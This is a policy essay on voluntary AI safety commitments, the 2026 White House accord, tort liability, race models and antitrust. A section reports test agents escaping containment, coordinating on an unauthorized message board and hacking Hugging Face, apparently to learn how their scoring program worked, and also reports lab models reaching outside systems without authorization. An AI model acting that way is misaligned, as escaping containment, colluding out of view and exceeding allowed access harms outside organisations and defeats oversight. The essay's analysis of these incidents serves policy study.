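# Voluntary safety commitments by AI labs: using liability protection and reputation to bring labs in, and making the commitments credible to the public

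## What AI labs have promised, and what the law already makes them answer for

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires. In AI policy, most of these promises come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually at a government's request. For example, a lab might promise to test a model before release or protect it from theft. Labs have signed several sets of these commitments since 2023, none of which includes a penalty for breaking them.

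In the United States, someone harmed by a company, including an AI lab, can sue it for money whether or not the company promised anything. But judges developed the rules for these suits with people and products in mind, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) fits poorly into both categories.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, groups their promises under safety, security and trust. The companies promised to have internal and external testers try to make a model misbehave before its release, and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that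 make up a trained model, and to let outsiders report flaws. Finally, they agreed to work on ways to mark AI-made content and to publish what their models can and cannot do.

The administration described the commitments as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order followed in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Congress never passed the legislation, so the promises, which the companies kept unevenly, had no legislation behind them for longer than anyone had planned. The promises also had a gap, because the companies agreed to test their models but not to hold one back if the tests went badly.

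The Seoul commitments partly closed that gap. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the British and Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China and two from the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would name the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This was a much stronger promise than anything in the 2023 text, but each company set its own thresholds, and no outside body could rule that a company had crossed one.

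### The attack on Hugging Face and what followed

In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would look at frontier models before their release. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the order as a response to the models' growing ability to break into computer systems. A month later, that ability was seen outside the laboratory.

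Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated separately and published its findings, also in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

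Other labs then came forward. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, adds Google to the list. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic alone are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing what the two labs count as an incident.

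*Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports the results of a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 American adults, conducted over four days ending on 20 September. Of those polled, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Slowing AI development down would be good in the view of 55% and bad in the view of 13%. Most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, and many doubted that the companies could regulate themselves.

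The margin of error was three percentage points, so the reported rise since August in the share who see AI's effect on society as negative (from 36% to 39%) may be noise. The larger gaps are too wide to be noise. In one of them, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% put staying ahead first. That result bears on the argument, common in Washington, that safety rules would give China the lead.

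### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September, a week after the poll came out, Trump and six executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord, although Jeff Bezos of Amazon and representatives of Microsoft were also at the White House that day.

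The text fills a single page, and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Every company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment is, roughly, whether a model does what its makers intend) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models must "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
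2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

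The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. "Over time," they wrote, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They added that they would carry out the steps whether or not any law required it.

Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, a legal commentary, points out that the agreement has no legal force or penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and sets up no government certification. It has no technical standard for what an auditor must test, and it names no auditors, whereas under California's SB 813 the state designates AI auditors as qualified. When a reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding in any way, he said he thought it was "morally binding".

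The Joint Commitment is stronger on outside and board-level checks than the 2024 Seoul text, which said nothing as definite about auditors or board committees. But it is weaker on when a company must stop, because its four layers include no threshold for halting training or withholding a model. Even if a lab's controls, auditor and board all worked well and all showed that its model was dangerous, the lab could comply with the document's wording as long as it "remediated" the problem in some way of its own choosing.

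On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate federal policy, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. According to Crowell & Moring, it is to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

The first step under the Joint Commitment came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. The White House's list now has SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the resulting dates. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have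 minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates are an improvement, because an outsider can now ask on a specific day whether a company has hired an auditor. But they are still modest, because the companies set their own minimum standards, "will aim to" is weaker than "will", and the White House statement, as reported, attaches no consequence to a missed date. The companies agreed to announce only their process for internal controls, and none promised to publish an audit.

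Labs have meanwhile continued to sign voluntary pledges. In November ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined Canada, France and four other countries in a "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes promises of some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. The Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development", followed in early December. They grew out of a meeting in Scotland to which King Charles III had invited AI developers and others. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that Google did sign these, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. Because the signatories differ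 from pledge to pledge, a lab can sign some pledges while avoiding the one that would burden it most.

### The case for the Joint Commitment and the case against it

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the fullest defense. It most values the document's flexibility. It argues that rules a government sets before any harm occurs tend to prescribe too much and become outdated as the technology changes. Under this approach, a lab designs its own controls and has to show an expert auditor that they are sound. The lab chooses the auditor, who needs no government license. Such an audit can find a flaw before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, the record of controls and audits helps the public and the courts tell recklessness from a true accident.

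Its speed also counts in its favor. The executives signed within eleven weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure. As Lange noted, the House of Representatives was then in recess until November, so quick legislation was impossible.

Cato also thinks the accord is more enforceable than it appears, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a lab that breaks a public promise. This is plausible for a factual claim, since a company that falsely announces it has hired an auditor has misled its customers. It is much less plausible for a word like "robust", and Cato itself asks which agency or document would determine whether a lab's controls are robust. It is also uncertain whether the FTC would want to bring such a case under a president who praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" when he presented the accord.

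Opponents mostly reject the idea that the companies can police themselves. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". Representative Yvette Clarke complained of a closed-door meeting and of promises "made and broken in secret". Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, a group that campaigns against AI data centers, compared the industry to an arsonist applying for work as a firefighter. Common Dreams collected these reactions from the day of the signing, and none of them engages with the four layers in detail. Still, the December milestones have done less to address Clarke's complaint than the others, since the public has no reason to believe a promise if it can't see whether the company keeps it.

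Cato worries that a new frontier lab that never signed the document would owe nothing under it, and that smaller firms had no say in rules that may one day govern them. The document also doesn't specify what sanctions the government may impose, or whether a clean audit protects a lab from legal action. Cato fears that the executive could decide these matters as it likes, for instance by imposing export controls that amount to a ban on a model, and it cites the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic as a warning. Warren, by contrast, expects too little to happen to a lab that breaks its word, but both complaints arise because the document doesn't set out the consequences of a breach.

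### Tort law, and why AI agents fit it badly

For now, the main legal consequence of careless AI development is a lawsuit. Tort law determines when someone who suffers a civil wrong, or tort, can make someone else pay for it. In the United States, it is mostly state law, made by judges case by case. This is why the labs are interested in preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter.

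Most claims over accidents are negligence claims. The injured person has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming people in her position. She also has to show that the company failed to take those precautions, that this failure caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

What counts as reasonable is the heart of it. The best-known test is Judge Learned Hand's, from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

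*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab could spend $1 million to seal off its test environment and so remove a 2% chance of a break-in costing others $200 million. The expected loss is $4 million, which is more than the $1 million precaution, so a lab that doesn't take it is negligent. Courts seldom do this calculation with real numbers, and for frontier AI nobody has a good estimate of the probability of harm, *P*.

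Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the company's carelessness, and that it was closely enough related to the risk that made the conduct careless. The company is therefore not liable for harm that results from a freakish chain of events.

Under strict liability, by contrast, the company pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts reserve it for a few situations, including unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and defective products. But when the complaint is about a product's design, many courts ask whether a safer design was reasonable, so much of the negligence test still applies.

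The Hugging Face attack is about as simple as an AI case could be for the injured side, because OpenAI built the agents, ran the test and chose the safeguards, but the usual legal claims still fit it poorly. If an OpenAI employee had intentionally broken in as part of the job, OpenAI would have been liable for what the employee did. Software is not a legal person, so there is no wrongdoer whose fault could pass to OpenAI. The federal statute on computer break-ins, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access, and by published accounts nobody at OpenAI knew at first that the access was taking place. Product liability covers products that a seller puts on the market, but OpenAI was still testing these agents internally, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product at all. A judge could declare the testing of such agents an unusually dangerous activity,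 but that would be a new step.

That leaves negligence, where the main difficulty is proof. A claimant would have to show what a reasonable lab would have done to contain 1,200 agents, and before July 2026 there was hardly any settled practice to compare with. A lab could also argue that nobody had foreseen such an incident, though each disclosure weakens that argument. The lab also holds the logs that would show what went wrong. Finally, a hack usually causes purely financial loss, and many courts refuse to compensate for that in negligence when there is no injury or property damage.

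Responsibility is even harder to assign when a customer is involved. For example, a business might rent an agent from a lab, and an employee might give the agent a loosely worded task. If the agent then breaks into another company through a security hole that company had neglected to close, the lab, the business, the employee and the other company might each have prevented the harm, and each can blame the others.

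The Joint Commitment could affect labs' legal liability even without a penalty clause. When a court decides what reasonable care requires, it looks at what comparable companies do. Cato suggests that the four layers might become an industry custom, which judges would then apply even to labs that never signed, although this would happen slowly, through litigation. If so, a lab without an external auditor would have to explain in court why it didn't have one.

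Under present law, keeping a voluntary commitment is evidence of care, but a judge or jury may still find that it was not enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court, in another opinion by Hand, held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Because labs can't be sure that keeping their commitments will protect them in court, they have a reason to want legal protection, which a government could offer in return for commitments.

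### The politics as of December 2026

Any such federal offer would have to get through a divided government. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). AI was part of the reason. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

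The new Congress begins in January 2027, but Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding safety mandates. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats are well short of that, and they are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a Senate filibuster. The National Law Review therefore expects hearings and subpoenas sooner than statutes, but says a bad defeat might soften Republican resistance.

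Members of Congress have put forward many proposals to regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June with support from both parties, comes closest to turning the Joint Commitment into law. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict than the bill, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, has a framework with enforceable federal standards and audits before release. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have the most restrictive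 proposal, which would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

Two proposals would address the gap in tort law by giving victims of hacking by AI agents a right to sue. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan has a discussion draft called the CLAIM Act. Under Trahan's draft, a developer would be liable when its system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful if a person had done it, so a victim would not have to find a person who had the intent. The draft would leave state law in place.

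These two bills would increase the labs' liability rather than protect them from it, and Democrats are divided on liability, as they are on licensing. For now, Congress is making voluntary requests, as presidents have since 2023. For example, the Democratic leaders of House committees want five frontier labs to tell Congress about any safety or misalignment incident no later than 48 hours after discovering it. The same leaders will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

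## Working out whether a lab gains by signing

### The signing condition

When a government asks a frontier lab to sign a voluntary commitment, the lab has to compare what happens if it signs with what happens if it stays out. It gains by signing if

*S* + *R* > *C*

Here *S* is the saving in expected liability, or how much less the lab can expect to pay people it harms in an average year. *R* is the lab's own reputational gain from signing. *C* is the yearly cost of compliance and delay, including auditors' fees and sales lost when a model comes out late.

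Each term counts only the difference that signing makes. If a lab already pays an outside auditor, the auditor's fee isn't part of *C*. For *R*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expect a good safety reputation to attract talented staff and customers, and safer development to limit the damage a serious incident does to a company's reputation. These are reasonable guesses, but they did not measure the effects.

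The following figures are invented. Two labs face the same risks and differ only in how much reputation they would gain by signing a commitment. Complying would cost each lab $300 million a year, including the cost of delay. Without the commitment, each lab has a 1% yearly chance of losing a $20 billion judgment, so its expected liability is $200 million a year. Outside audits would halve that chance, reducing expected liability to $100 million. Legal protection for labs that sign would halve it again, to $50 million. Signing would therefore reduce each lab's expected liability by $150 million a year.

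| | Saving in liability | Own reputational gain | Total gain | Cost | Signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lab, partial protection | $150m | $200m | $350m | $300m | Yes |
| Second lab, partial protection | $150m | $120m | $270m | $300m | No |
| Second lab, full immunity | $200m | $120m | $320m | $300m | Yes |

Full immunity brings the second lab in because it saves that lab the whole $200 million. But a legal rule applies to every signatory, so the first lab gets immunity too, although it would have signed for less. People harmed by the two labs can expect $250 million a year in compensation if only the first lab signs ($50 million from the first lab and $200 million from the second), but nothing if both sign under full immunity. Anyone who insists that every lab sign has to offer the protection that the most reluctant lab demands, which gives every lab a reason to exaggerate its reluctance.

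Protection also has limited power to bring labs in, because it is never worth more to a lab than the liability the lab expects. In the example, a lab whose reputational gain is under $100 million stays out even with full immunity. If a lab's lawyers put the yearly chance of that judgment at 0.1%, its expected liability is only $20 million and immunity is worth very little. Such a low estimate would be defensible, given how badly tort law fits AI agents. The Hawley-Murphy and Trahan proposals would make it easier to sue over hacking by agents, which would raise labs' expected liability and give Congress more to bargain with.

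### Gains that every lab shares

The condition leaves out any reputational gain that goes to the industry as a whole. Suppose an accord reassures the public so much that Congress drops the idea of a moratorium, which is worth $500 million to every frontier lab. A lab that refused to sign would get the $500 million too, as a free rider, so the sum appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

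With only half a dozen frontier labs, though, the shared gain doesn't cancel out completely. One refusal might make the public doubt the whole accord, and the lab that refused would then lose some of the shared gain. The second lab in the example is $30 million short of signing, so it would sign without extra protection if it expected refusing to cost it more than $30 million of that gain.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), by the political scientists Potoski and Prakash, uses the economic theory of clubs to explain why companies join voluntary programs. Many members can enjoy a club's benefit at once, but outsiders can't get it. A company could cut its pollution without joining a club. By joining, it gains the club's brand, which helps customers, neighbors and regulators judge conduct they couldn't easily see for themselves.

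Their example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. Setting up the required system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility. Comparing about 3,700 American facilities, they estimated that certified ones obeyed pollution law better than they would have without joining. They also mention that joining has a drawback, because an outside audit may uncover violations for which regulators may then punish the company. A lab's audit reports could likewise end up as evidence against it in court.

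Potoski and Prakash point out that once every company belongs to a club, membership does little to distinguish any of them. The economic model in *Green Clubs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, centers on the tension between extra members diluting the club's reputation and companies outside it free riding. This is a serious problem for AI commitments. If the second lab's reputational gain fell from $120 million to $80 million once everyone had signed, the lab would be $20 million short of breaking even, even with full immunity.

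On the other hand, a single frontier lab that didn't sign would be news, unlike one factory among tens of thousands. When all the other labs have signed, *R* is mostly the embarrassment a lab avoids by not being the exception. This probably matters more than dilution while the public is paying attention, and less once the public loses interest.

Companies with middling records are often the most eager to join a voluntary program. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 appealed more to companies with mid-range environmental records than to leaders or laggards. The same could easily happen with AI labs, since a lab already known for caution would add little to its reputation by signing, and a lab with weak controls would have to spend the most to comply.

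Governments can offer members relief from legal burdens, which private clubs can't, but this hasn't made government clubs popular. *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) studied the voluntary programs of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that those with the largest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. To join the 33/50 program, a company only had to write a short letter promising to cut its releases of at least one of 17 chemicals by any amount. The EPA sent back a certificate and never checked whether the company kept its promise, and about 1,300 facilities joined. Performance Track offered fewer routine inspections and lighter paperwork, but it had only about 550 members after eight years. Project XL, which demanded the most and offered the largest rewards of the three programs examined in detail, had roughly one twenty-fifth as many members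 as 33/50.

Coglianese and Nash attribute this to the political risk an agency runs when it does favors for companies it is supposed to regulate. The agency protects itself by screening applicants more strictly as the reward grows, and the stricter screening deters companies. Congress would face the same pressure if it gave AI labs legal protection. Suppose it offered full immunity but required controls costing another $100 million a year. The second lab would then have to pay $400 million to gain $320 million, so it would stay out. The comparison is imperfect because the EPA's rewards were small, while protection from liability could be worth a lot to a lab. Still, it is a reason to doubt that more generous protection always brings more signatures.

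The six companies signed the Joint Commitment without any legal protection, most likely because it required little change from them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, claims that every signatory already operated all four layers. This may be an exaggeration, since the companies later gave themselves until 31 December to hire the external auditor. But if the claim is roughly right, *C* was close to zero, and even a small reputational gain was enough to make signing worthwhile.

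### When delay means losing a race

How much a lab loses from a delay depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

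A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The number *e*, called enmity, is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, that is, when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

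*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, teams choose full safety. When *μ* and *e* both equal 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams settle on 0.2, and the chance is 80%. The teams would all do better if they raised their safety together, since their odds of winning would stay the same, but a team that raised its safety alone would often lose.

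Suppose that $100 million of the $300 million in the invented example pays for controls and audits, and the other $200 million is business lost to rivals that release their models first. If every rival accepts the same delay, most of the $200 million loss disappears. The reputational gain would then be enough for the second lab to sign without legal protection. A believable assurance that rivals will also sign could do more than immunity to bring labs in, without leaving injured people worse off.

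When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions when the second team is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when nobody knows how capable any team is. This is a problem for commitments that require labs to publish test results, though an auditor could publish its verdict on a lab's safeguards without revealing how capable the unreleased model is.

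The model is deliberately simple, with one winner and one choice of safety level, and it has no penalties. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added penalties and asked who should be penalized. In their model, pairs of developers race for a large prize. In each round, a developer can work safely, which is slower and costs money, or cut corners. A developer that cuts corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Over time, developers copy the strategies that have earned the most.

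Without penalties, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. In most of the paper's calculations, cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Developers then choose safety if the probability is above about 78%. Below about 33%, they cut corners and are collectively better off for it. In between, they cut corners because each gains individually, even though they would be collectively better off being safe.

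Han and colleagues first tried blanket sanctions, which slow down anyone who cuts corners. When these sanctions were strong and did little harm to the developer imposing them, they also suppressed risk-taking where the risk was low and taking it benefited the developers. A regulator could avoid this only by knowing the risk in advance, which is hardly possible with a new technology. When a sanction harmed the developer imposing it as much as the offender, much of the unwanted corner-cutting continued.

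They then let developers agree to be safe before the race began, and sanctioned only those that agreed and broke their word. Developers still took risks where the risk was low, and in the middle range they cut corners less than under blanket sanctions. The results were similar whether the other developer or an outside institution applied the sanction.

In the model, letting developers refuse to commit makes the race safer because the most successful strategy in much of the middle range was conditional. A developer using it worked safely with a partner that had also committed, punished that partner for cheating, and cut corners against anyone who had refused, so refusing gave no head start. The Joint Commitment has no such condition and no sanction. When sanctions in the model were weak, developers that committed and then cut corners could survive.

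The result supports voluntary commitments less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The calculation covers only the developers' own earnings, so a disaster ruins the developer's profits but harms nobody else. Counting harm to the public would shrink the range in which cutting corners is "collectively preferred". It would also make the mechanism that disciplines refusers look worse, because that mechanism works by making the committed developers unsafe too. The model also assumes that a developer can see whether its partner is cheating, and its population is 100 developers who imitate each other, whereas there are only a few frontier labs. Han and colleagues expect the same pattern in races with more than two developers, but they leave commitments among larger groups to future work.

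### The labs most likely to stay out

A lab that is behind in the race has the weakest reasons to sign. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams choose less safety because taking risks is their best chance of winning. A lab that is behind also tends to have fewer customers to impress and less money for a court to award to its victims, so *R* and *S* are both small. It might still sign if investors or big customers insisted.

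The Joint Commitment requires companies to monitor their models during deployment, but developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer or take it back. Complying fully might mean giving up open release, which is the whole business for some of these companies. AI Central adds that open-weight and mid-sized developers would have to build the internal teams and board committees from nothing.

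American legal protection is worth something to Chinese labs only if they expect American courts to make them pay damages. A lab with few customers and no assets in the United States has almost no liability to avoid, so its *S* is close to zero however generous the protection is. Politics also discourages Chinese labs from signing. The accord's six signatories were all American, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared three days after the signing. Zhipu AI's signature in Seoul in 2024 suggests that a Chinese lab may still join when the invitation is international.

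European companies are somewhere in between. A company like Mistral may have American customers and therefore some liability in America, but protection in American courts doesn't cover claims in Europe. The European Union's AI Act already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so signing would require relatively little more of them. It would also do little for their reputation if European customers trust the law more than a pledge made in Washington. Mistral did sign the Paris call in November.

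Since protection can't bring all of these labs in, a government might instead make it more expensive to stay out. The economist William Nordhaus proposed this for climate policy. *The strength of weakness* (2020) describes his plan for a climate club whose members would charge a uniform duty on all imports from non-members, whatever the carbon content of the goods. An AI version might limit government contracts to signatories, which would add the value of those contracts to the left side of the condition without taking anything from injured people. But if the penalty for staying out is large enough, the commitment is voluntary only in name. The limit would also have no effect on a lab that sells nothing to the governments involved.

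### Why some labs ask for binding rules

On 9 September 2026, three weeks before the White House signing, OpenAI asked Congress to regulate it. In the company's statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised support for state laws until Congress acted. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes his view that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company asked for testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment, a requirement the Joint Commitment lacks.

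The simplest explanation is that a law binds a lab's rivals as well. If every frontier lab in the country has to accept the same audits and delays, none can free ride, and none falls behind a domestic competitor by complying. A lab that sincerely wanted a strict law could still refuse a strict pledge, because the pledge would slow it down but not its rivals. This could explain why the accord asked for less than any of the signatories had publicly demanded, which AI Central finds suspicious. An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs, which may be why OpenAI also said that compatible international standards would be necessary.

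This explanation does not easily account for the timing. In March 2025, Axios (2025), reporting an interview with Lehane, observed that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting the policies they needed to grow and beat China. Their rivals could free ride in 2025 just as easily as in 2026, so something else must have changed. OpenAI points to the recent jump in capabilities, but its agents had also broken into Hugging Face, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several states were passing their own laws. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, had already described the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a national standard, and a company that expects regulation anyway has good reason to help write it.

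Some critics therefore think the labs really want rules they can shape, which would burden smaller competitors. According to AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the labs' safety campaign a "moat" strategy, meaning that the cost of compliance would keep competitors out. OpenAI's stated position partly addresses this criticism. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI wants the rules to cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, and doesn't want them used to restrict open models. Under rules with those limits, small firms would have no compliance costs at first.

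But OpenAI also wants the rules to depend on what a model can do, not on the size of the company. If an open-weight model became as capable as the leading closed ones, Congress would have to either restrict it or exempt it from the tests its competitors face, and OpenAI's position doesn't settle which.

The details of a proposal are better evidence than its sponsor's motives. Precise rules written by someone else would satisfy a lab that only wanted its rivals bound, but a lab that wanted influence would prefer broad terms that it could help fill in later. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) published a critique of a proposed federal framework that appears to be OpenAI's. It found that the provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depended on the term "severe risk", which the framework didn't define. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and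 Innovation, would later develop the missing evaluation methods with the companies it would evaluate. OpenAI's published blueprint likewise builds federal oversight around one primary institution for frontier AI safety.

There is also some evidence in the other direction. On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which, according to NDTV, it had lobbied against. Two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with AI audits. This was a real change, but OpenAI gave up little by endorsing those two, because the governor signed both the same day.

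Both explanations are probably true. A lab would want a law in order to bind its rivals, and would want the important definitions left until later so that it could influence them. The practical response for legislators is to write the definitions and tests into the statute, or to give that job to people the labs don't choose.

### Antitrust limits on slowing down together

If labs can't wait for a law, they might try to agree among themselves to slow down. AI Central notes that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace of development. But American antitrust law makes such an agreement legally dangerous. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. They could see a pact to delay new models as that kind of agreement. Anyone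 it injured could sue for three times the damage, and protection against accident claims wouldn't cover those suits.

Wanting to protect the public is a poor defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The government also has reason to distrust industry pacts about safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to slow the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled.

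Each lab can still legally decide on its own to hire an auditor or hold back a dangerous model. Labs can also usually develop safety standards together, because courts weigh the benefits of standards against any harm to competition. The legal risk grows when they discuss release dates, or when one lab promises to pause if the others do. Unfortunately, the race models suggest that such conditional promises are the most likely to work.

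Punishing a lab that breaks its commitments raises a similar problem. If the other signatories agreed to stop doing business with it, they could face a claim for an illegal boycott, so it is safer for a public body to impose the penalty. Han and colleagues found that penalties from a public body worked about as well as punishment by competitors.

Congress can exempt an agreement from antitrust law, but a president's presence at the signing doesn't make it lawful. The FTC enforces that law alongside the Justice Department, and a chairman who already sees the safety campaign as a way to keep out competitors is unlikely to overlook a joint slowdown. Asking for legislation is much safer, because the Supreme Court has allowed competitors to lobby together since *Noerr* (1961), even for a law that would hurt other companies. If Congress then required every lab to pass the same safety tests before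 release, each could comply without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

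## Forms of legal protection that can be offered in return

A legislature can offer labs several kinds of legal protection in return for a commitment. Without protection, a person injured by a lab's model usually has to prove negligence, and if she succeeds, she recovers her whole loss. Some protections change what she has to prove, some limit what she can recover, and the weakest do neither. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

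| Protection | What the lab must show | What the injured person must prove | What she can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity or a complete defense | That it met the condition, such as holding a certificate | An exception, such as intentional misconduct | Nothing, unless an exception applies |
| Cap on damages | That the cap covers the claim | Carelessness, causation and loss | Her loss, up to the cap |
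| Rebuttable presumption of care | That it met the condition | The same, with enough evidence of carelessness to overcome the presumption | Her whole loss |
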